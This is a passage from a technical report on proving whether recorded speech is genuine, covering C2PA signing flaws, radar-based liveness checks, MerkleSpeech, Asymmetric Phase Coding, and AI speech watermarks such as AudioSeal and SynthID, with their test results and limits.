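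Camera makers have the same problem with photographs of screens. In September 2026 Apple introduced Reference Image, an iPhone camera mode that signs image sensor data without using C2PA. Developers quickly objected that someone could point the phone at a picture on a screen (InfoQ, *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor*, 2026). Sony tries to catch this by checking that the subject was three-dimensional. Sound offers no such easy cue, because a loudspeaker is a real object making real sound in the room. Some research designs use extra sensors to check for a live speaker, but the C2PA checks described above include no such test.

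A forger can exploit a flaw in the recording device instead of playing fake speech to it through a loudspeaker. The clearest public case involved photographs. Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6 III camera in August 2025. Within weeks, a user showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode, which combines several shots into one picture, would accept an unsigned image from another camera. The Z6 III merged that image with one of its own shots and signed the result as its own capture. Nikon suspended the signing service in September 2025 and then announced that it would revoke the certificates it had issued.

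The Nikon user faked Content Credentials without breaking current cryptographic standards, which C2PA's FAQs say would be necessary. The hash and signature worked properly, but the camera signed pictures it shouldn't have. A voice recorder could easily fail in the same way. Many recording apps let people import a file, record over part of it or mix two tracks. If an app marked the result as a fresh capture, anyone could use it to sign a cloned voice. An assessor reviewing how an app protects its keys might not test its mixing feature.

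Revoking certificates can also cast doubt on genuine pictures signed under them, and it can only begin after somebody reports the flaw.

Someone who copies the signing key out of a legitimate app can sign any file as if the app had recorded it, and checking software will report "trusted" until the certificate authority revokes the certificate. The conformance programme sets key-storage requirements to try to prevent such thefts. Short-lived certificates limit the damage, and Truepic advertises them as a way to revoke some certificates while others stay valid. C2PA can also set an end date for its trust in an entire certificate authority.

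Finally, the signer can lie. A producer could insert a cloned sentence, mark it as an ordinary human edit and sign the file with the station's legitimate software. A signer can also misrepresent a genuine recording. In one scenario in C2PA's guidance, a man takes another person's old video of civil unrest, strips its manifest and signs it again to pass it off as recent. A news producer searches a database of manifests, finds the original with an earlier time-stamp and rejects the new version. The same kind of search could expose a years-old speech presented as last night's, but only if the original author had signed the recording and stored its manifest, which hardly anyone has done for speech so far.

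Apple cites such weaknesses as its reason for not adopting the standard. Apple (2026) argues that provenance attached after capture can be compromised at any point in the editing chain without the viewer being able to tell. Apple has a rival product to promote, and its own design requires people to trust the Apple cloud service that develops and signs the picture. Still, the criticism applies to the mayor's clip, because the listener has to trust the recording app and the editing program, and a fault in either one would not show in the result.

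### Privacy and cost

The people who most need to prove that a recording is real are sometimes those most at risk if they are identified. The human rights group WITNESS began building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago, partly because people kept claiming that real footage from Syria was false. Gregory (2026), in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, recalls that work and welcomes cameras that can sign what they capture.

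WITNESS has also warned that Content Credentials could identify people who need to stay anonymous. *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI* (Masnick, 2026) includes a scenario from WITNESS's privacy report. A documentary filmmaker uses editing software with C2PA support because her distributors require it. When she installed it, she entered her name, email address and country. Later she wants to pass footage of corporate wrongdoing to investigative reporters anonymously, but the software may have linked the footage to her.

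C2PA's core standard leaves names out, and software can redact assertions, but a signed recording can still expose the speaker. Extensions can add names, and a company that collected a name at installation may still hold it. Time, place and device can identify a speaker without a name, especially if only a few people were in the room. The World Privacy Forum notes that C2PA's own analysis of possible harms includes loss of control over personal information and enforced suppression of speech. An anonymous source may be safer not signing the recording at all.

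Cost is a smaller obstacle, though it is higher for some developers than others. The specification is free to use, but certificate authorities set their own fees, which vary with the security level. A podcaster who uses a conforming editing program may never deal with an authority directly, but the maker of a small recording app has to handle the legal agreement, security documents, certificate fees and queue, even though few of its customers may have asked for a signature.

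A cheaper option for a small station that can't wait is to sign with its own certificate and give that certificate in person to the newsrooms that use its material. Their staff can then add it to the address book in their checking software. This works between organisations that already know each other, but a member of the public who opens the same clip would see only "valid", which a forger can also get with a homemade certificate.

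## Three designs that tie a signature to the speech itself

A Content Credential signs a file, which leaves speech with two weak points. Converting the file usually breaks or deletes the signature, and a signing app will sign sound from a loudspeaker as readily as sound from a person. Three public designs tie the signature more closely to the speech, though none fixes both weak points. OriginStory, from a team at Arizona State University, checks that a living body produced the sound in front of the microphone. MerkleSpeech and Asymmetric Phase Coding, both from 2026, put a mark into the sound so that software can still reach the signature after the file has changed.

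### A signing chip behind the microphone

A simpler design moves signing from the app into the recording hardware. In *On-Device Watermarking*, Kherraz (2025) proposes an "Authenticity Signature Chip" that would sit just after the converter that turns a microphone's voltage into numbers. Each chip would hold its own secret key and sign the sound before any other software could process it. Later edits would follow the C2PA standard.

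Kherraz cites Blu-ray licensing as a precedent. Companies need a licence to make Blu-ray players, each device has its own keys, and the licensing body can lock a hacked player out of future discs. Kherraz argues that governments could enforce a similar scheme for microphones and cameras more easily than rules on AI models, because there are fewer hardware makers and they work in fewer countries. The comparison is weaker on the buyer's side. The owner of an unlicensed player notices that it can't play the disc, but a recording from an unlicensed microphone plays normally, and listeners have little reason to refuse it while almost all recordings are unsigned.

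Kherraz acknowledges two further problems. Any edit, even noise removal, breaks the chip's signature, so listeners would need the original to compare with the published version. If a key belongs to one microphone, anyone can link all the recordings made with it, which could expose a journalist. Giving many devices the same key would hide the individual, but a thief who extracted that key could forge recordings from all of them. Kherraz prefers to give each chip a set of keys and let it pick one at random each time.

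The chip would also faithfully sign a clone played through a loudspeaker, and OriginStory is an attempt to prevent that.

### OriginStory and the body behind the voice

In 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, chose the winners of its Voice Cloning Challenge, a contest for ideas to protect people from harmful cloning. OriginStory was one of three top entries that shared $35,000. The others were DeFake, which adds inaudible distortions to a person's real recordings to make the voice harder to clone, and a classifier from OmniSpeech. Pindrop won a separate award for its detector but received no money because the company was too large to qualify. The FTC took the results as a sign that there is "no single solution" to the problem.

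OriginStory checks audio against signals from the speaker's body. To make a vowel, a person pushes air through the vocal folds, which open and close at least 90 times a second, and the skin of the neck moves with them. A small radar pointed at the neck can detect this movement from shifts in the phase of the reflected radio waves. Arizona State University's *Grounding media in the human body in the age of AI*, an interview with Visar Berisha, the engineering professor who co-founded OriginStory, also lists heartbeat, breathing and the movements that shape words as signals. If the signals match the sound from the microphone, software marks the audio as human with a watermark or a signature in the stream.

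The team's published evidence covers the physics. For *A Speech Production Model for Radar* (2025), Lenz, Rong and colleagues seated 66 people in a sound booth, 25 centimetres from a radar, and asked them to hold an "ah" for about five seconds and then read eight sentences. The radar and microphone signals come from the same vocal folds, but the mouth and throat reshape the sound before it reaches the microphone. The researchers therefore estimated the effect of the vocal tract, removed it from the sound, calculated how the vocal folds must have moved and compared the result with the radar signal. On average, the calculated movement was closer to the radar signal than the raw sound was, with a spectral distance of 3.97 against 4.59. The improvement was too consistent across the 66 people to be chance.

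This supports the claim that the two signals share a source, but the study did not include any fake speech or measure how often a check would be wrong. The radar is also reliable only for sounds made with the vocal folds vibrating, which leaves out consonants such as "s" and "t". The researchers excluded anyone with a diagnosed respiratory or speech disorder, but a device that certifies human speech would have to work for those people too. Someone who speaks through a voice clone because illness took their voice would presumably fail the check, even though they chose every word. Berisha's interview mentions a data set of about 100 people and strong performance "in controlled settings", but gives no performance figures.

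In *VoxAnchor*, a separate team, Han, Yang and colleagues (2026), ran the missing kind of test on a similar system. They used the same model of radar with 21 volunteers, who read set texts in English and Chinese from 25 centimetres away. They trained a neural network to judge, in steps of 300 milliseconds, whether a radar signal and a piece of sound belong together. Its equal error rate was 1.7% for telling matching pairs from mismatched ones, and 4.7% when the researchers replaced single words with other words from the same speaker. The best of three audio-only models had an equal error rate of 32.7% on the word-replacement task.

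They then put a loudspeaker where the speaker's throat had been. The system accepted more than 97% of genuine speech, fewer than 5% of replayed recordings and almost no synthetic speech. A loudspeaker's surface vibrates with the whole sound, including high frequencies that the body damps, so the radar records a different pattern.

Accuracy depends heavily on the radar's position. The equal error rate stayed below 5% up to half a metre but exceeded 30% at one metre, and it reached 41% when the radar was 60 degrees off to the side. Vigorous arm gestures raised it to 23%. The system therefore suits a person at a desk or a podcast host, but not most press conferences. Han and colleagues assume that an attacker can't tamper with the sensor. They did not test a mechanical device that imitates a moving throat, which they consider technically difficult to build.

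OriginStory was still a prototype in 2026. That spring, Berisha and Mounir Ibrahim of the signing company Truepic wrote in RedTech, a radio industry magazine, that OriginStory "is developing capture hardware" with a radar sensor next to the microphone. They expect it to be small and cheap enough for headsets, laptops and eventually phones. The FTC had described an entry that used sensors "already integrated in many devices", but the prototype that the television station ABC15 reported on after the award already used a radar, and Triolo (2024), in *Proving human authenticity of recorded voices*, called it a special microphone. The difference matters because a method that needs a new part can spread only as fast as people replace their equipment. The State Press' *AI or human?* (2025) quotes Berisha on an interim device that "might clip onto the top of a computer monitor".

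Almost all of these descriptions come from Berisha, his company or the university that employs him, and none includes an outside test of OriginStory itself. If the device works as described, a pass would prove that a living person produced the speech at that moment. It would not identify the person, so an impressionist imitating President Biden would pass.

### MerkleSpeech and the signed chunk

A check at the microphone doesn't help a listener if the result gets lost on the way. Ono (2026), in *MERKLESPEECH*, deals with this later stage, and in particular with quotation. In the example of the mayor's interview, nobody could check the 30-second clip against the signed 40-minute original without the whole file. MerkleSpeech would let the listener check the clip piece by piece. The station's software would prepare the interview as follows:

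1. It cuts the interview into 1,200 chunks of two seconds and hides a watermark in each. The 32-byte payload contains an ID number for the recording, the chunk's position and a pointer to the signer's key.
2. It computes a fingerprint of each marked chunk, 256 bits that summarise its spectrum. Here the fingerprint serves to check a chunk, whereas a search service would use it to find one.
3. It hashes each fingerprint together with the ID number and the position.
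4. It joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, then does the same with the results until only one hash is left. This structure is a Merkle tree, and the last hash is its root.
5. It signs the root and stores it in an online repository, along with the hashes that a checker will need.

The tree lets a listener check one chunk without the rest of the recording. Suppose a recording has four chunks and the listener has the third. The listener's software hashes that chunk's fingerprint and fetches two values from the repository, the hash of chunk four and the joint hash of chunks one and two. If the root it rebuilds from these equals the signed root, chunk three was part of the signed recording, in that position. For the mayor's interview, the software would need eleven hashes per chunk, and the station would not have to release the other 39 and a half minutes.

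Ono distinguishes two levels of checking. At the attribution level, the software reads the watermark, looks up the record and verifies the signature on it. At the strict level, it also recomputes the chunk's fingerprint and follows the tree to the root. Ono tested both on recordings of people reading English aloud, using 695 unaltered chunks and 90 chunks for each alteration.

| Change to the sound | Passes attribution | Passes the strict check |
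|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Mild clipping of the loudest peaks | 100% | 100% |
| Resampling to 8 or 12 kHz and back | 100% | 0% |
| Faint noise (30 decibels below the speech) | 100% | 0% |
| Filter that keeps only 300–3,400 Hz, roughly the telephone band | 86% | 0% |
| Moderate noise (20 decibels below) | 61% | 0% |
| Loud noise (10 decibels below) | 0% | 0% |
| Room echo | 0% | 0% |

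No false match occurred at either level in 1.5 million two-second windows of unmarked speech.

Ono designed the strict level to fail after any real change to the sound, and concludes that a chunk passing only attribution came from this issuer and has changed since. That isn't enough to settle the mayor's dispute, because the result is the same whether a website resampled the chunk or someone replaced a word in it, and most clips that reach the public have been converted in some way. A more tolerant fingerprint might survive harmless processing, but it would also miss more edits. Ono leaves that version to future work.

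The test also includes no compression, whether MP3 or a phone codec, and Ono names neural codecs, which rebuild speech with a neural network, as an important next test. Every test edit fell exactly on a two-second boundary, which makes perfect splice detection almost automatic. A producer would cut where the sentence starts. The watermark is fairly strong, with about one thirty-second of the speech's power at the default setting, and Ono measures quality only by this ratio, without listening tests. At a much weaker setting, the watermark was unreadable after moderate noise.

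The station would have to keep the repository online for as long as anyone might want to check a clip. It would also have to help people read the watermark, since the prototype's decoder needs a secret key and the public part of the check can't start until the payload is decoded. A strict pass then proves that the chunk's fingerprint matches what the key holder signed. This is strong evidence that the chunk is unaltered, although two different sounds can in principle share a fingerprint. It doesn't show that the mayor spoke, because a station could enrol a cloned voice in the same way.

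### Asymmetric Phase Coding and the signature in the sound

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Phase Coding Audio Watermarking*, write the entire signature into the sound, so they do not need the repository. In their tests the signer adds a 49-byte message, enough for a station's name and a date. With the 64-byte signature, a length field and 30 bytes of error correction, the payload is 1,160 bits, more than 70 times the size of a 16-bit watermark. Anyone with the signer's public key can check the signature offline.

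The software splits the recording into short frames and measures the loudness and phase (the point a wave has reached in its cycle) of each frequency. It writes one copy of the payload by setting the phase of selected frequencies to one of two values, one for 0 and one for 1. MP3 and similar codecs disturb phase but roughly preserve loudness, so the software writes a second copy into the loudness differences between neighbouring frequencies, nudging each difference to an even step for 0 or an odd step for 1. The public key determines which frequencies carry which bits. The checker repairs up to 15 damaged bytes in each copy and accepts the clip if either copy yields a valid signature. For a message of this length, the clip must last at least 4.09 seconds.

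The broadest test used 2,048 ten-second clips from 15 public collections, nearly half of them music. Yang and colleagues checked each clip unchanged and after seven kinds of processing, including MP3 and OGG compression at 128 kilobits per second, resampling and cutting off the end. The share of clips with a readable, valid signature ranged from 97.1% after OGG to 99.4% with no processing. No clip passed with the wrong key, and no unsigned clip passed.

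The signature also survives much of the processing a podcast goes through. In a test on 1,000 clips of read speech, 97.9% still verified after five rounds of MP3 compression, and 92.3% did after the researchers silenced the first 40% of the clip. Noise-removal software, which an editor might well run on an interview, did more damage. On 300 clips, 83% of signatures survived one such program and 62% survived another. Yang and colleagues don't claim that the signature survives changes of speed or pitch, reverberation, neural codecs or re-recording. They also accept that an attacker who studies the public layout can erase the signature with little loss of quality.

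Phone audio was the weakest category in the 2,048-clip test. It consisted of 72 clips from simulated emergency calls recorded at telephone quality. The default setting verified 94.4% of them unprocessed, 86.1% after MP3 compression and 72.2% after OGG compression. These results were lower because the default writes the loudness copy between about 2,150 and 7,300 Hz, where these calls have only 4.5% of their energy. Yang and colleagues also built a narrowband setting that writes this copy between about 350 and 3,600 Hz, and it verified all 72 clips in all eight conditions. The sample is small, though, and a setting that failed 2% of the time would still verify all 72 clips in almost a quarter of such tests.

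More importantly, the researchers signed recordings of calls after the calls had ended. This shows that an emergency service could sign its archive, but not that a signature would survive transmission over a call, where a phone codec compresses the sound far more heavily. The paper lists tests with Opus, a codec common in internet calls, at rates as low as 12 kilobits per second, but it reports no codec results below 96. Landline calls typically use 64 kilobits per second, and mobile calls far less.

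A valid signature proves that the key holder signed the embedded message and that nobody has altered it. By default, it proves nothing about the surrounding sound. Yang and colleagues copied signatures from 195 signed clips into unrelated recordings, and 188 of them still verified. A forger could therefore copy a station's signature from a genuine broadcast into a recording of the mayor's cloned voice.

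An optional mode addresses this by also signing a 511-bit summary of the recording's low frequencies. The checker recomputes the summary and tolerates up to 12 differing bits. Every transplant failed in this mode, including those into the most similar recordings among 5,607 candidates, whose summaries differed by at least 192 bits. The mode is somewhat less robust. After MP3 compression, 96.1% of read-speech clips verified, compared with 99.7% in the default mode. These attacks all moved a signature into a completely different recording. Yang and colleagues did not report a test that changed one word of a signed clip, and the checker could miss a small change because it tolerates some differing bits.

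The code is public in two programming languages, and checking a signed clip takes about three milliseconds on one processor core. Signing lowers sound quality somewhat. On PESQ, an automatic speech-quality score with a maximum of 4.64, signed read speech scored 3.82, compared with 4.45 for AudioSeal, a watermark with a much smaller payload. Finding the right key could take longer. The key determines where the bits are, so a listener who doesn't know who signed a clip has to try every candidate. The slower version of the software needs about a third of a second to reject an unsigned clip, so trying 1,000 stations' keys would take over five minutes. The listener also needs a way to confirm that a key belongs to a station, which C2PA handles with certificates and a trust list.

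### The mayor's interview under each design

The three designs differ most in how they would handle particular kinds of trouble.

| Event | OriginStory | MerkleSpeech | Asymmetric Phase Coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| A forger plays a clone to the recorder | Should refuse it; the similar system of Han and colleagues accepted fewer than 5% of replays | Signs it | Signs it |
| A podcast host converts the clip to MP3 | Depends on the watermark or manifest that carries the result | Untested, and the strict check would almost certainly fail | 99.7% of read-speech clips still verify at 128 kilobits per second |
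| Someone replaces one word | Depends on the same carrier | The strict check fails, as it also does after a harmless conversion | The default check may still pass; the optional mode is untested on single words |
| Someone plays the clip over the phone | No published result | No codec tested; a telephone-band filter alone left 86% attribution | No reported result at phone bit rates |

Only OriginStory addresses speech played through a loudspeaker, and Asymmetric Phase Coding has the best evidence of surviving compression, so it would make sense to combine them. Berisha and Ibrahim propose carrying OriginStory's result in a watermark or a C2PA manifest, which would allow this, but the published tests cover each part alone. A station starting now could use only Asymmetric Phase Coding, since OriginStory needs hardware that is still in development and Ono had only announced plans to release MerkleSpeech's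 code. It should choose that method's optional mode, because otherwise the station's signature could end up on somebody else's clone.

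## AudioSeal, a watermark for generated speech

Asymmetric Phase Coding lets a station mark the recordings it wants people to trust. A company that sells synthetic speech can instead mark the speech it generates. Researchers at Meta published a watermark of this kind, AudioSeal, in 2024. San Roman, Fernandez and colleagues (2024) explain how it works and report their own tests of it in *Proactive Detection of Voice Cloning with Localized Watermarking*.

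Most earlier watermarks were designed for a different purpose. Film studios, for example, put a different mark in each copy they hand out so that they can trace a leak, as Fernandez recounts in *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025). A studio with a leaked film knows that it carries a mark and only has to read it. Someone checking a voicemail doesn't know whether it carries a mark, and most of the audio they check will have none.

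San Roman and colleagues ran WavMark, the strongest earlier watermarking system for speech, on 10,000 unmarked recordings. The calculation of its false positive rate, which is how often it would report a mark by chance, assumes that its decoder returns ones and zeros equally often. The decoder returned zeros more often, so the calculated rate was far too low for a message made up of zeros.

### How the two networks learn

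AudioSeal consists of two neural networks, a generator and a detector. The generator takes a recording and produces a second, much quieter signal of the same length. Adding the two gives the marked speech, s_w = s + δ, where s is the original speech and δ is the watermark. The detector takes any recording and estimates the probability that the watermark is present in each sample, at 16,000 samples per second. The generator only marks existing recordings, so a company can run it on the output of any speech system.

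Meta trained both networks together on 4,500 hours of speech, cut into one-second pieces. For each piece, the training software does the following:

1. The generator computes a watermark and adds it to the speech.
2. The software picks five stretches of a tenth of a second. In each one it restores the unmarked speech (40% of the time), inserts silence (20%), inserts sound from another recording (20%) or changes nothing (20%).
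3. It applies an edit, such as a filter, an echo, noise or a change of speed. It chooses more often the edits that the detector handles badly.
4. The detector scores every sample of the original and of the edited version.
5. The software computes several losses, which are numbers that measure how badly the networks did, and adjusts both networks to reduce them.

The masked stretches in step 2 force the detector to learn where the watermark starts and stops. At each sample, the detection loss applies a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the detector gave to the right answer. On a marked sample, a score of 0.9 gives a penalty of about 0.1, and a score of 0.1 gives about 2.3. The loss is the average penalty over the whole piece.

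With only that loss, the generator could learn to add a loud hiss that any detector would find, so other losses penalise audible watermarks. AudioSeal's new loss relies on auditory masking, in which people fail to notice a quiet sound when a louder one occupies the same frequencies at the same time. The software divides the speech s and the watermark δ into frequency bands and short time windows. For each band and window, it computes l = loudness(δ) − loudness(s), so −40 means that the watermark is 40 decibels quieter than the speech there.

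The loss is the weighted sum Σ softmax(l) × l. Softmax turns the differences l into weights that add up to one, with most of the weight on the highest. If one cell has a difference of −10 and another −40, almost all the weight goes to the first. Training therefore lowers the watermark mainly there, where a listener is more likely to notice it, and barely lowers it in the second cell, where it is already inaudible. The resulting watermark gets louder and quieter with the speech that covers it.

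The generator can also hide a 16-bit message, such as an identifier for the model version that produced the clip. An extra layer in the generator mixes the message into the watermark, and the detector has sixteen additional outputs that each estimate one bit. The detection score is separate, so software can find the watermark without knowing the message.

The software averages the scores over the whole clip and flags the clip as watermarked if the average exceeds 0.5. This default works poorly for spliced recordings. If a forger inserted one second of watermarked cloned speech into nine seconds of real speech, the average would be about 0.1 and the software would not flag the clip. The checker would have to apply the 0.5 threshold to each sample to find the inserted second.

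### Sound quality against WavMark

| Measure | AudioSeal | WavMark | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech-to-watermark ratio | 26.0 dB | 38.3 dB | Higher means a quieter mark |
| PESQ, automatic quality score | 4.47 | 4.30 | Higher |
| ViSQOL, automatic quality score | 4.83 | 4.73 | Higher |
| STOI, intelligibility score | 0.997 | 0.997 | Higher |
| Listeners' rating out of 100 | 77.1 ± 6.4 | 71.5 ± 7.2 | Higher |

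AudioSeal's watermark has about one four-hundredth of the speech's power, and WavMark's has about one 6,700th. AudioSeal still did better on PESQ and ViSQOL, which model what people hear, presumably because it puts its extra energy where the speech masks it. Listeners, who gave the unmarked originals 80.5 on average, also rated AudioSeal higher than WavMark, but the margins of error overlap, so the listening test doesn't show a clear difference.

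### Detection after ordinary edits

To test each edit, San Roman and colleagues applied it to 10,000 marked and 10,000 unmarked ten-second clips. Most of the edits were harsher than those used in training. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Edit | AudioSeal, clips classified correctly | WavMark, clips classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| MP3 or AAC compression | 100% | 100% |
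| Echo | 100% | 93% |
| Speed raised by a quarter | 99% | 50% |
| Filter that removes sound above 500 Hz | 99% | 50% |
| EnCodec, a neural codec | 98% | 51% |
| White noise | 91% | 50% |
| Filter that removes sound below 1,500 Hz | 61% | 100% |
| Average over all edits tested | 96% | 85% |

AudioSeal failed badly only when a filter removed the low frequencies, which contain most of the energy in speech and most of AudioSeal's watermark. That filter also degrades the speech so much, to a PESQ score of 1.85, that a fraudster would gain little from using it.

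These figures somewhat overstate how well AudioSeal would work in practice, because the researchers chose the best threshold for each edit after seeing the scores. A social platform has to choose one threshold without knowing how each clip has been edited. The edits also did not include a phone codec. AudioSeal passed a test with a filter that kept 500 to 5,000 Hz, which is mildly encouraging for phone calls, but phone codecs do much more than filter. AudioSeal has done much worse in independent tests since 2024, especially those with other neural codecs and deliberate attacks.

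The tests were also too small to show how often the detector would raise false alarms at scale. San Roman and colleagues give the example of a platform that processes a billion clips a day, where wrongly flagging one clip in a thousand would leave people a million clips to review daily. A test with no false alarms in 10,000 clips is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about three in 10,000, or 300,000 false alarms a day on that platform. On AudioSet, a collection of everyday recordings, the detector wrongly flagged 0.11% of clips, which would come to 1.1 million a day.

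For edited speech, the paper reports how closely the stretch flagged by the detector overlapped the stretch that was marked. When one second of a ten-second clip carried the mark, AudioSeal's overlap was 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match, and WavMark's was 0.35. However, the paper's appendix gives 0.80 for AudioSeal in what it describes as the same test, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

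Tracing a clip to a model version is harder than detecting the watermark. The software compares the decoded message with the list of messages in use and picks the one that differs in the fewest bits. According to the paper's introduction, this is almost perfect with 1,000 versions. With 10,000 versions, and averaged over the edits, AudioSeal found the mark and named the right version for 56.4% of clips. Among the clips it detected, it named the wrong version in 11.8%. A company that used the message to identify customer accounts would risk accusing the wrong customer, so it should check any match against its own logs.

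AudioSeal's detector is also much faster. It processes an unmarked clip in about 3 milliseconds, while WavMark takes 1.7 seconds because it has to try decoding at many starting points before ruling out a mark. This speed matters a lot on a platform where most uploads are unmarked.

### The comparison with a classifier

The paper also compares AudioSeal with a classifier on speech from Voicebox, another Meta system, which can fill in missing parts of a recording. Voicebox regenerated the missing speech in recordings of about five seconds that had 30%, 50% or 90% of their speech sounds removed. Both methods separated the results from untouched recordings without error.

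They then made the task harder by reducing each real recording to a spectrogram and rebuilding the sound with a vocoder, the component that turns a spectrogram into a waveform. People had spoken every word in these recordings, but the sound now had the same kind of processing traces as synthetic speech. When Voicebox had regenerated 30% of the speech sounds, the classifier was right 70.4% of the time and wrongly flagged 19.4% of the rebuilt human recordings. Its accuracy rose to 90.7% when Voicebox had regenerated 90% of the speech sounds. AudioSeal again made no errors.

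San Roman and colleagues conclude that the classifier was partly detecting the vocoder. Outside the laboratory, it could therefore flag genuine speech as generated if the speech has passed through software that rebuilds sound, such as a neural codec. The comparison favors the watermark, though, because the researchers had watermarked every Voicebox clip themselves, and only the classifier can detect generated speech that has no watermark.

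### The software Meta released

The paper advises companies to publish the training code but keep the trained detector secret, so that attackers can't use it to erase the mark. But Meta put both the trained generator and detector online, and since April 2024 their licence has allowed commercial use. A company that wants a private detector can train its own pair with Meta's code.

AudioSeal has been updated since the paper. According to its download page on PyPI, version 0.2 can watermark speech in small pieces as a system generates it, which a live voice agent needs, and the detector can check a single piece. AudioSeal also works well at 24 and 48 kHz, according to the page, whereas Meta trained the original networks at 16 kHz. The page dates version 0.2 to December 2024, but the changelog dates it to December 2025, which fits better with the release of version 0.1.7 in April 2025. The page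 lists no scores for the new streaming models, so the 2024 results apply only to the original models.

### Companies that mark their speech

Google's watermark, SynthID, is probably the most widely used. It launched in August 2023 for images only, according to PPC Land, a trade news site. Google DeepMind extended it to audio that November, starting with its music model Lyria. PPC Land reports that Gemini 3.5 Live Translate, which speaks translations aloud, puts the mark in the waveform of its synthetic speech. By May 2026, Google said it had marked 60,000 years' worth of audio, including music, according to *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI* (2026).

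OpenAI previously used its own watermark in Voice Engine, its voice-cloning model. An update to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced that from July 31, 2026, "supported audio" from ChatGPT and from its service for developers carries SynthID. OpenAI's checking service looks for both Content Credentials and SynthID in images, but only for SynthID in audio, so it has no other way to identify an OpenAI speech clip that has lost its watermark.

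ElevenLabs, whose software produced the fake Biden voice in New Hampshire, also announced that it would use SynthID. Fletcher's *Detecting audio generated by ElevenLabs with SynthID* says that the company began with speech generated by free users and would extend the watermark to everything it generates. ElevenLabs' *Is my audio being watermarked right now?* says that this extension would take place throughout July 2026 and that no audio from before June 2026 has a watermark, so the Biden clone would test as unmarked today. Later ElevenLabs help pages use "watermarking" instead of "SynthID" without explaining the change, so it isn't clear which technology the company uses now.

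Resemble AI, a smaller voice company, released its PerTh watermark as open-source software in 2023. In June 2026 it launched a rebuilt version to fix four weaknesses, including vulnerability to pitch shifts and filters, and then made watermarking the default. In *The Watermark Can't Be Optional Anymore. So We Made It the Default*, Ahmed (2026) reports that Resemble can detect the mark with close to 99.9% accuracy. Ahmed is Resemble's head of product and doesn't describe the test behind the figure, so it can't be compared with the AudioSeal results.

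The timing of these launches is partly due to the EU's requirement to mark synthetic content, which began to apply in August 2026. Ahmed cites this requirement as the main reason for Resemble's change, and InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* (2026) reports a similar response among large AI companies.

### Which detector reads which mark

Google's SynthID Detector was open only to selected testers until October 2026. Anyone can now use it after logging in with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account (Simons, 2026, *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all*). It also reads watermarks from OpenAI, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Kakao, with Apple to follow (Google DeepMind, *Google SynthID*).

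| Detector | Who can use it | Marks it reads |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID Detector | Anyone with a Google, Apple or OpenAI account | Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao |
| Gemini, Google's chatbot | Its users | Google only |
| OpenAI's checking page and developer service | The public and developers | OpenAI only |
| ElevenLabs' Audio Detector | Signed-in users, free | ElevenLabs only |
| AudioSeal | Anyone, on their own computer | AudioSeal only |

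A SynthID detector cannot necessarily read every SynthID mark. ElevenLabs wrote in its help text *Audio Detector*, when it still used the SynthID name, that its detector would not find SynthID marks from other platforms and that no other platform could find its own. The companies probably use separate keys or separately trained versions, though none of them explains this.

A robocall firm that received a clip like the Biden message today would therefore have to know which company's detector to use. If ElevenLabs had generated and marked the clip, Google's detector would miss the mark, and only ElevenLabs' own page would find it. An employee who tried several pages would still have checked only for marks from companies that offer a detection page.

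According to ElevenLabs' current documentation, *Audio detector*, the tool falls back on a classifier if it finds no watermark, and a detection by either method gives a positive result. ElevenLabs says that, for unmodified files, the classifier finds 80% of ElevenLabs speech and 99% of its positive results are right. The 99% figure depends on how much of the test audio came from ElevenLabs. Someone who gets a positive result needs to know which method produced it, because a classifier's estimate is much weaker evidence than a watermark.

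OpenAI's *Content provenance* is more explicit about negative results. It says that "not detected" does not prove that a person made the content, and does not rule out OpenAI's tools, since the clip may come from an older model. OpenAI also tells users not to infer an account or an individual creator from a positive result.

Someone who suspects a caller's voice is AI-generated would have to record the call and upload it. OpenAI's developer service accepts at most 60 seconds of audio per file, so checking a 40-minute interview would take 40 uploads. The service also limits how often customers can use it and forbids repeated queries aimed at removing a watermark. These restrictions inconvenience fact-checkers, but they make it harder for an attacker to test whether the watermark is gone.

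### Generators that add no mark

A watermark detector can find only clones whose makers cooperated by marking them, and this limits it far more than its error rate does. If a detector finds 98% of marked clones, but only 40% of the clones in circulation are marked, it will find about 39% of all clones. A perfect detector would find 40%, whereas raising the marked share to 50% would let the original detector find 49%.

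*Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI* points out that many public models a fraudster could use still produce unmarked output. Even within one company's service, some speech may be unmarked. ElevenLabs, for example, generally doesn't mark speech from the third-party models it offers. Marking speech by default on a paid service, as Resemble does, prevents careless omissions and makes abuse easier to trace, but it has no effect on someone who uses a different service.

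Open models are the hardest case for watermarking. AudioSeal's example code adds the watermark to finished speech as a separate step. A hosted service can run that step on its own servers, where customers can't skip it, but someone who runs a speech model on their own computer can leave it out.

Developers could instead train the model so that everything it generates carries the mark, which would leave no separate watermarking step to skip. Fernandez's thesis describes such a method for images. This approach would make the mark harder to avoid in a new open speech model, but it can't change copies of older models already downloaded, and people with enough computing power can train their own model.

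Partial marking can also make classifiers less reliable. If a developer trains a classifier on marked synthetic speech and unmarked human speech, it may learn to treat the watermark as the sign of a fake. Ahmed cites June 2026 research by a Resemble colleague, Nicolas Müller, in which such a classifier got worse at recognising unfamiliar fakes, missed clones whose mark someone had removed, and could flag a real person's voice as fake. Resemble's remedy is to watermark both the real and the synthetic training clips, so the classifier has to find some other difference between them.

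## Tests of removing and forging audio watermarks

A speech company's watermark is useful only if software can still read it when someone checks the clip. Ordinary processing, such as compression for a website, can destroy the mark, and so can an attacker. An attacker can also add a mark to a real recording so that checkers mistake it for AI speech. Designers mostly test their own watermarks against the kinds of processing they trained them to survive, so outside tests tend to give worse results.

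### Nine watermarks and 22 kinds of attack

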